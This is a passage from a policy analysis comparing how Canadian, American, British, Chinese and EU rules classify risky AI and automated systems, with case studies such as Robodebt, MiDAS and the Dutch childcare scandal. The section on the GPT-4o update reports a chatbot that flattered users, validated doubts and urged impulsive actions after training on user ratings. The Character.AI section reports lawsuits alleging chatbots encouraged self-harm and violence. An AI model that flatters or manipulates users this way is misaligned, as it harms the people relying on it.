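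Several of the department's answers were matters of judgment. It said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high, and that any effects would probably be brief and reversible. EU lawmakers, by contrast, regard people who rely on benefits as typically vulnerable. A more pessimistic department could well have reached Level II for the same model.

Employment and Social Development Canada says the worst error is to classify a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more. The model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy, but it is unclear from the published assessment how many of the closed cases would be mistakes. If one in ten were, closing 100,000 cases would produce 10,000 errors, though some would favour claimants who had been overpaid.

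Staff check a random sample of the claims. Officers also recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but this safeguard depends on the client suspecting an error. Level I requires a general explanation of the system on a government website, but does not require notifying the people whose cases the system sorts.

### The fourth review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed enforcing the directive more strongly and applying it to more institutions. Before a system launched, a senior official would have to send the Secretariat a summary of how it met the directive's requirements. A separate government directive would list unacceptable uses, such as social scoring and police action based solely on a predicted probability of crime. The AI Act bans practices similar to both.

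The review also proposed ending the exemption for agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Government of Canada's 2024 scope guide still listed them as excluded. The June 2025 edition doesn't, which suggests the exemption has ended.

The clearest change is that the questionnaire grew from 51 risk questions to 65. It now has more questions about how well a system works for people of different backgrounds. Internal services stayed in scope, and none of the main proposals tied a system's level to the size of its audience.

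### The American "principal basis" test

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has one demanding tier rather than four levels. Uses in that tier, called high-impact AI, must follow minimum risk management practices.

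A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
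- strategic assets, including classified information

The test has two parts, how much the AI's output contributes to a decision and what effect the decision has. The second part is broad. For the first, OMB doesn't define "principal", but the wording "a principal basis" leaves room for more than one, so a fraud score might qualify even if an officer also reads the claimant's file. Human oversight doesn't rule out a high-impact classification. But an agency can use AI in a sensitive process without triggering the requirements if the output isn't a principal basis for its final decision or action.

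That makes the American test narrower than the Canadian one for enabling uses. Canada's directive would cover a system that produces a summary an officer glances at before deciding on a benefit. Under M-25-21, the agency would first have to determine how much the decision rested on the summary, and the Department of Homeland Security's classifications show that this is contentious.

To make classification easier, OMB lists fifteen categories in which AI that serves as a principal basis is presumed to be high-impact:

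- safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control
- movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
- attack or active defence that could cause significant injury
- work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents
- design, construction or testing of equipment and infrastructure whose failure would be dangerous
- medical diagnosis, treatment and devices, and some health insurance decisions
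- access to government facilities, or their security
- sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions
- removing protected speech or limiting its reach
- law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects and forecasting crime
- risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country
- biometric identification of people in publicly accessible spaces
- access to critical services and benefits, including fraud detection
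- hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal of federal employees
- translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision

None of these categories depends on how many people use a system or whether the public can access it. The category on federal employees covers the kind of tool that Canada left out until 2023.

Canada put the Employment Insurance model in the lowest of its four levels. If an American agency closed benefit cases on a model's prediction, without an officer looking at them, the prediction would probably be a principal basis for the action, and the use would therefore be presumed high-impact, the top tier in the United States.

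### Ways out of the high-impact tier

An agency can decide that a use in one of the fifteen categories is not high-impact. An official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who must give the explanation to OMB on request and can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons. As with the exceptions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, the organisation that benefits from the lighter treatment makes the judgment.

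For uses that remain high-impact, the agency must at least test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, keep monitoring the system and train its operators. It must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a person. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it has to stop using the AI. However, the Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

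A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. When possible, the agency should notify people who may interact with the AI and let them opt in or out.

The number of people affected can influence scrutiny under M-25-21's pilot exemption, because a smaller trial is more likely to count as limited in scale. Keeping a pilot small reduces its expected harm, but not how severe the harm is for each person. An agency that tests a benefits score on 500 real claimants could qualify for the exemption. Canada's rules would cover the same pilot if the score contributed to decisions about those claimants.

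The right to opt out may also fail to cover people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. OMB offers the right to individuals who "may interact with the AI". If only officers see the score, an agency could read that phrase as covering the officers but not the claimants.

M-25-21 excludes AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular application for an agency. For example, it excludes a model that a scientist uses to study proteins but covers a prototype built to screen an agency's job applicants, although the prototype may qualify for the pilot exemption. The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems.

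### The 2025 inventory

Most agencies must list their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory contained 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, so the minimum practices don't apply to about 88% of the listed uses.

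Secondary sources differ on how many agencies reported (56 in GovExec, 41 in AI Analytics) but give the same number of uses. That total leaves out much everyday AI, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, such as summarising long reports, generating code and sorting incoming email. Agencies still had to list any high-impact use individually. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the inventory.

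OMB doesn't let agencies keep an AI use out of the public inventory merely because it isn't public-facing, so the inventory is valuable for finding internal tools. But its fields don't include how many people use a system or are affected by it. Nobody can use the inventory alone to calculate whether the uses with the largest audiences are also the most harmful, or to compare the expected harm of two fraud scores.

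Agencies differ greatly in how fast and how widely they adopt AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The share of uses that an agency labels high-impact depends partly on its work, since a hospital system makes more medical decisions than a statistics office, and partly on how strictly officials read "principal basis". Readers can't separate these two causes using the published label alone.

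Agencies had to meet the minimum practices by 3 April 2026. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, and that some removed the high-impact label from particular uses. Some of these changes may have been right, because officials had to look closely at the uses for the first time. But the timing raises doubts, because removing the label also removes the duty to comply or stop using the system.

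OMB's reporting guidance does little to help outsiders judge such changes. It gives agencies a form and a deadline for reporting waivers, but no comparable procedure for reporting written decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

Agencies' disclosures about high-impact uses also have gaps. AI Analytics found that, for each of the main safeguards, about seven in ten agencies stated nothing. These agencies did not necessarily break the rules, because OMB required the answers only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, and some agencies may have had none.

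### The British standard

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to tell the public about their algorithmic tools. A tool is in scope if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions with a public effect. A tool that influences no decisions can therefore be in scope because of its audience alone.

Audience matters for the choice of institutions as well. The standard is mandatory for central government departments, and for other central public bodies if they deliver public services or deal directly with the public. The British approach would catch both the fraud score and the website chatbot, as this comparison of four systems shows:

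| System | Canada | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud score that only benefits officers see | In scope | High-impact if a principal basis for action | In scope if it significantly influences decisions |
| Public chatbot that points people to web pages | Out of scope | Normally not high-impact | In scope |
| Chatbot that advises officers on individual benefit cases | In scope | High-impact if a principal basis for action | In scope if it significantly influences decisions |
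| Tool that summarises news articles for staff | Out of scope | Not high-impact | Out of scope |

The British regime relies on audience more than the other two do, but only to bring more systems into scope. An internal tool can still qualify through its influence on decisions, so keeping a fraud score off a public website doesn't exempt it.

Covering harmless systems, such as some chatbots, also creates fairly little work for British departments, because under the standard they have to publish a record but not provide the testing or appeals that M-25-21 requires. But the public may learn about a dangerous tool from its record without the tool becoming any safer.

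The government made the standard mandatory for departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. People affected by an internal tool benefit little from the standard's broad scope if the department never publishes the tool's record.

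## When does public exposure predict harm?

The British standard's use of audience makes sense if public exposure itself adds risk, and for some kinds of harm it clearly does.

### The case for audience

Rare faults add up across a large audience, and tests before release can't rule them out. Suppose a developer tries a chatbot on 3,000 people and none of them comes to serious harm. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to roughly 3/n, so the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chatbot would harm 20 people if it reached 20,000 and 500,000 if it reached 500 million.

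A public product also reaches people its provider didn't have in mind. An employer knows who its staff are and can train them, while the provider of a public app often knows only the birth date a user typed in. Character.AI, a companion service where people chat with AI characters, had more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites these figures from a court filing by a coalition of state attorneys general. The true share of minors was probably above one in ten, since a child can get an adult account by entering a false date.

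Wider access also makes deliberate misuse easier, such as a student making a fake nude picture of a classmate.

Outsiders can also check public products without anyone's permission. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites where users could turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the sites appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom, and only two of those verified that visitors were adults. The researchers would have needed a government agency's cooperation to examine its internal software in the same way.

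Perhaps the best argument for using audience as a proxy for risk is that rules based only on a system's effect on decisions miss some serious harms. A companion chatbot can do a lonely teenager a great deal of harm, but such a rule would put it in the bottom tier with a museum chatbot because it doesn't decide whether anyone gets a loan, a job or a visa.

### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

A wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III into a dependent and sexualised relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Two families in Texas sued over minors aged 11 and 17. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that a chatbot told one of the minors to harm himself and encouraged violence against his parents. ABC 17 News reports that OpenAI has also faced lawsuits over young people's suicides, so the alleged problem isn't limited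 to products sold as companions.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of the families' lawsuits. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026), and the settlements do not establish how far the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI the same month and said the service had more than 20 million monthly users.

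Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms, and put its business up for sale. The bankruptcy is weak evidence about the harm. The company mentioned potential litigation costs, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that it had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

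If the allegations are true, the harm depended mainly on how the chatbots were designed and who used them. A service with a hundredth of the users could have offered the same 14-year-old the same chatbot. The size of the audience affected how many teenagers and people in crisis came across it.

The attorneys general seem to see the problem similarly. They want any buyer to check ages without relying on self-declared birth dates, limit minors' open-ended chats, add safeguards for users in crisis, and remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors. None of these conditions limits the size of the audience.

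### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported delusions.

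The fault came from training, which teaches a model to produce responses that earn high scores. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. The flaw was in the design, but users contributed to it because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

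OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch. They seemed to like it, including its sycophancy, so the trial gave no warning. The automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

OpenAI gave no count of people harmed, and most conversations probably had no lasting effect. But with so many users, serious harm could be very rare and still affect many people. If the update led one user in a million to make a damaging decision, that would be 500 people.

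The large audience also helped to end the episode. By Sunday 27 April, feedback from users and other signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A larger audience increases the harm a fault does each day, but it can also get the fault fixed sooner. A similar fault in a program with 30 users would last about 180 times as long if it went unnoticed for two years.

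### Nudification tools

The 181 websites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study received more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. Some charged as little as $1 per image. The people harmed are mostly women and girls whose photographs were uploaded by someone else, not the users themselves. Audience still helps predict harm here because the users cause it.

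Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides something close to an experiment on access. Users of the social network X, which xAI owns, could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, about 14 times as many. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

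On 8 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A smaller audience led to less visible abuse, and Conger and colleagues don't report any change to the model. This isn't a clean experiment, however, because interest might have faded by itself after the first week, and some users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, where they could still make sexual content in private.

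The abuse came from the feature's design as well as its reach, and from users who wanted to humiliate or control someone. X later blocked requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped producing images of them in bikinis, but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The company could have added this block before the feature reached millions of people.

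The Digital Omnibus's ban on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers cite the widespread use of these systems as one reason for the ban and warn that they "enable abuse at scale". But the ban applies regardless of how many users a system has. It covers providers who intend a system to make such material, and providers whose system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it and lacks adequate safeguards.

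Audience size can help authorities decide which sites to act against first. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the EU ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. All these sites do much the same thing to their victims, so the ones with the most traffic probably do the most harm. Audience size would be a far less reliable way to compare the harm from a nudification site with the harm from a fraud score.

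### Rules that depend on exposure

China uses public exposure to decide whether its interim measures on generative AI apply at all. The measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Covered services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, according to AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

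The government didn't give a specific reason for leaving out internal use. The Fushun government's official Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, repeats the exclusion and describes a general policy of giving equal weight to development and security. It also lists the dangers that concerned officials, including false information, discrimination and misuse of personal data. False information spreads mainly through public services, but an employer's private tool can discriminate just as easily as a public one.

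The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) offer a more practical explanation in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"). They write that the final text made the exclusion explicit after public comments on an April 2023 draft. In their view, the exclusion greatly reduces the burden on developers who are still building models and reassures companies that want to use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. Neither reason is evidence that internal systems are safer. Other Chinese laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, still apply to these systems.

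China has since added rules that depend on the number of users. Measures on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The authorities identify a risky kind of product by its design and use audience size to decide when it needs another assessment.

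The much higher threshold of 45 million monthly users, about 10% of the EU's population, comes from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. Platforms and search engines that reach it must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits. Lawmakers reasoned that services with so much reach can harm society in ways that smaller ones can't.

The threshold wasn't written for generative AI, but the European Commission now uses the law against AI harms. Authorities opened investigations into X under the Digital Services Act and EU data protection law almost immediately after the Grok scandal, according to Seck and Maier (2026). When the ban on nudification apps took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of these apps, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’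 apps starts to apply*.

The table shows which systems each rule would cover if they operated where it applies.

| Rule | Trigger | Character.AI | Ten largest nudification sites | In-house chatbot that advises benefits officers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's 2023 measures | Any offer to the public | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's companion threshold | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Yes | No, not companions | No |
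| EU's Digital Services Act threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | No, too small | No, too small | No |

A threshold of 45 million is too high to cover most AI products that have caused scandals, but it works better for the services through which people find those products. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Nudification websites are harder to cut off through such services, because more than half of the visits to the ten largest were direct and only a quarter came from search engines.

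### Public chatbots that did little harm

Putting every public system in a high tier would include many that don't belong there. In November 2022, for example, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the claim because its policy didn't allow refunds after travel. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's advice and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including fees and interest.

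Other passengers may have received the same advice and simply paid. Even if 1,000 of them each lost C$650, the total would be C$650,000, and refunds could make up for nearly all of it. An ordinary small-claims procedure dealt with this kind of harm without a special tier for AI.

New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, could have done more damage than Air Canada's. Journalists at The Markup found in March 2024 that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The journalists documented wrong answers but no losses. Any losses would have fallen mainly on workers and tenants, who had no reason to know that a chatbot was involved. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Air Canada's that public exposure is an over-inclusive test.

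A rule based on exposure can cover hundreds of products, and exposure alone gives a regulator no way to choose among them. China's register held 439 generative AI services by 30 June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and local authorities had recorded another 233 applications that used registered models.

### Reporting bias

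Counts of AI incidents could help test whether public exposure predicts harm if they separated public systems from internal ones. The counts by Li and Velázquez and their colleagues instead separate people who used a system from people who didn't. A claimant flagged by an internal fraud score and a woman shown in a fake nude are both non-users, but only the woman was harmed by a public product.

Even if a database correctly sorted incidents by whether the system was public or internal, the counts would be misleading, because harm from public products is easier to see. Suppose, using invented rates, that journalists, courts and researchers learn of one in ten harmful incidents with public systems but only one in 1,000 with internal ones. A database with 95 public incidents and 5 internal ones would then represent about 950 public incidents and 5,000 internal ones. Readers would conclude that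 public systems cause 19 times as many incidents, when internal systems cause about five times as many.

The Grok figures show the same bias within a single product. Conger and colleagues could count millions of images because the chatbot had posted them publicly on X, but the estimates leave out whatever people made privately in Grok's app.

Some harm from public products also stays hidden. A woman may never learn that someone has made a fake nude of her, and a person who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice may not blame the chatbot. But users of a public product can compare experiences and publish screenshots, which someone wrongly flagged by an internal score usually can't do.

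## What happened when internal tools decided cases about citizens?

Errors in internal tools can stay hidden for years, but three such tools did so much damage that governments had to investigate: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS program and a Dutch model for checking benefit applications. Each produced results about people who had no control over the tool. These cases are famous because they went badly, so they show how much harm an internal tool can do but not how often such tools fail.

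### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. It pursued debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry. The department compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

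A hypothetical example with a simplified benefit rule shows the effect of this. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$150. A worker has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She reports everything correctly.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
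| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight while in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings over the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight while claiming | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |
| Benefit received | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The tax record and the worker's own reports were both right. Averaging created the debt by moving half of her wages into months when she had earned nothing. The method would have been correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so it could have passed a test that used only people with steady jobs, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging served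 students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Recipients got the result as a letter or a demand for money. They could enter income details on a government website, so part of the scheme had a public audience, but they had no control over the method. Some couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed. The department also passed some debts to private collectors.

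*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. That amount is about a thousand times what passengers would have lost if Air Canada's chatbot had misled 1,000 of them.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme began in 2015–16 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases during those years, but this did not end its use. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days of users' complaints, but its users could have switched to another chatbot, while people on benefits had no other welfare department to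 go to.

The inquiry concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces parts of the inquiry's report, the inquiry also strongly criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the privacy regulator, two of the bodies that might have stopped the scheme earlier.

Compensation took longer still. Victims brought a class action in 2019, and the government settled it the next year. RNZ (2025) reports that the settlement comprised more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, or about A$280 each. The victims appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action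 Appeal Settlement*, this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the Federal Court approved it. Late registration closed on 15 May 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system identified suspected fraud by benefit claimants and assessed penalties. In tens of thousands of cases, no employee reviewed the finding before it took effect.

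Some of the errors came from averaging income, as Robodebt did, but over a shorter period. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. If a worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, averaging would show $400 in each of the 13 weeks. The worker's truthful report of no earnings in the other nine weeks would then look like fraud. The program also lacked information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system.

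The 93% in that title comes from the state's first review. The program had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The state's final count, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered more cases and gave a lower error rate:

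| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

These figures leave out another 4,955 cases that were settled on appeal. In all, the fraud findings concerned 49,910 people.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Whether they had made a mistake or committed fraud still made a large financial difference to them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

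An earlier release gives a different explanation, but both can be true. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to averaged wages, but it covered only 6,872 reversals, in cases where staff had been involved. About 4,900 of those were averaging errors, or roughly 11% of all the reversals the state eventually made.

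Cases that an investigator had seen were reversed less often, which suggests that human review helped. But the program may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators, so the comparison isn't fair. Even with investigators involved, a great many errors remained.

The people the agency had accused and those who represented them brought the problem to light. In August 2015, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) described "a mounting chorus of critics". That month, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, after doing so for 22 months. The review of the cases took until August 2017, when the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In the meantime, the state's auditor had found that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them. The lack of explanation would have made errors harder to contest.

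### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit as an advance, based on their estimate of their income. Toeslagen, then a department of the tax authority, paid the benefit and recovered any overpayment. Over many years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

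Toeslagen also used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff would check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the use of parents' nationality, describes the model. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Applications that more closely resembled the incorrect examples scored higher.

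Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. They had to look for problems without being able to see which indicators had raised a score. Parents saw only the consequences, which could be a delayed payment or a request for documents.

One indicator raised an applicant's score if they did not have Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm this for March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said the practice began in 2013. Toeslagen removed the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had objected. The regulator ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

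The investigation by the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began with a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it didn't use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019, Toeslagen's director conceded that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. So even a regulator that could legally demand documents had a wrong account of an internal tool for nearly two years. Toeslagen shut the model down for good in July 2020. The regulator's penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), imposed fines totalling €2.75 million.

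The number of victims of the wider scandal is disputed. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400, for a total of nearly €1.8 billion. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The responsible minister rejected this in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the surviving records of letters to parents aren't enough to establish who was a victim, and declined to reopen the assessments.

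Far fewer of these parents can be linked to the model. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of what happened to the people the model selected, covers April 2013 to November 2019. In that time the model selected almost 93,000 applications (about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit) from more than 80,000 people. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. As of January 2024, only about 5,500 of these people were recognised victims of the scandal. Most victims evidently came to the department's attention in other ways, such as investigations of whole childcare providers.

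### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that helped decide which applications for social assistance needed investigation. According to the city's entry in a public register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points and learned from past cases. An employee would check each application it flagged. Like the Dutch tax authority's model, it was an internal tool.

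Even so, Amsterdam tested the model for bias, found some, and revised it before trying it on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city dropped the system after officials judged that it was still not fair or effective enough.

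The tests before the pilot were useful, but the revised model still had faults that only showed up with real applicants. Some of those applicants may have faced an unnecessary investigation. But the city stopped after a pilot, whereas the tax authority had used its model for more than six years. Amsterdam could also decide to stop without waiting for a whistleblower, because it had set out to measure fairness. After a public records request, the city gave MIT Technology Review and its partners several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants.

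It took statistics to find Smart Check's faults, but anyone who worked through Robodebt's calculation for one person who had earned wages for only half the year would have noticed the false debt.

### Would today's rules have caught them?

The table assumes an organisation covered by each rule launches the same system now, and that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have started. "Caught" means the system would face the rule's scrutiny, which might or might not have prevented the harm.

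| System | Audience test | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | M-25-21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Missed, except perhaps the online form | Probably missed, not AI | Caught | Missed, not AI |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Missed | Missed if it only followed written rules | Caught | Missed if it only followed written rules |
| Dutch risk model | Missed | Caught, high-risk | Caught, unless the tax agency is exempt | Probably caught |
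| Smart Check | Missed | Caught, high-risk | Caught | Unclear |

A test based on audience would have missed the part of every system that caused the harm. A regulator might have noticed Robodebt's online form, but checking whether the form worked would not have revealed that the debt calculation was wrong.

The misses under the AI Act and M-25-21 come from how the rules define AI. Neither rule exempts a system because only staff use it, but M-25-21 leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, and the AI Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference. The errors that Michigan described in MiDAS also came from fixed rules and missing data, although the program could fall within the definitions if part of it learned from data.

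Regulators would need to fix these two gaps separately. Replacing the audience test with a test of how a system affects decisions would cover the Dutch model, but it would still miss Robodebt if the law treated the scheme as ordinary software. Broadening the definition of AI would not help if the rule still exempted internal tools. Canada's directive avoids both problems because it covers systems, however simple, that make or support administrative decisions.

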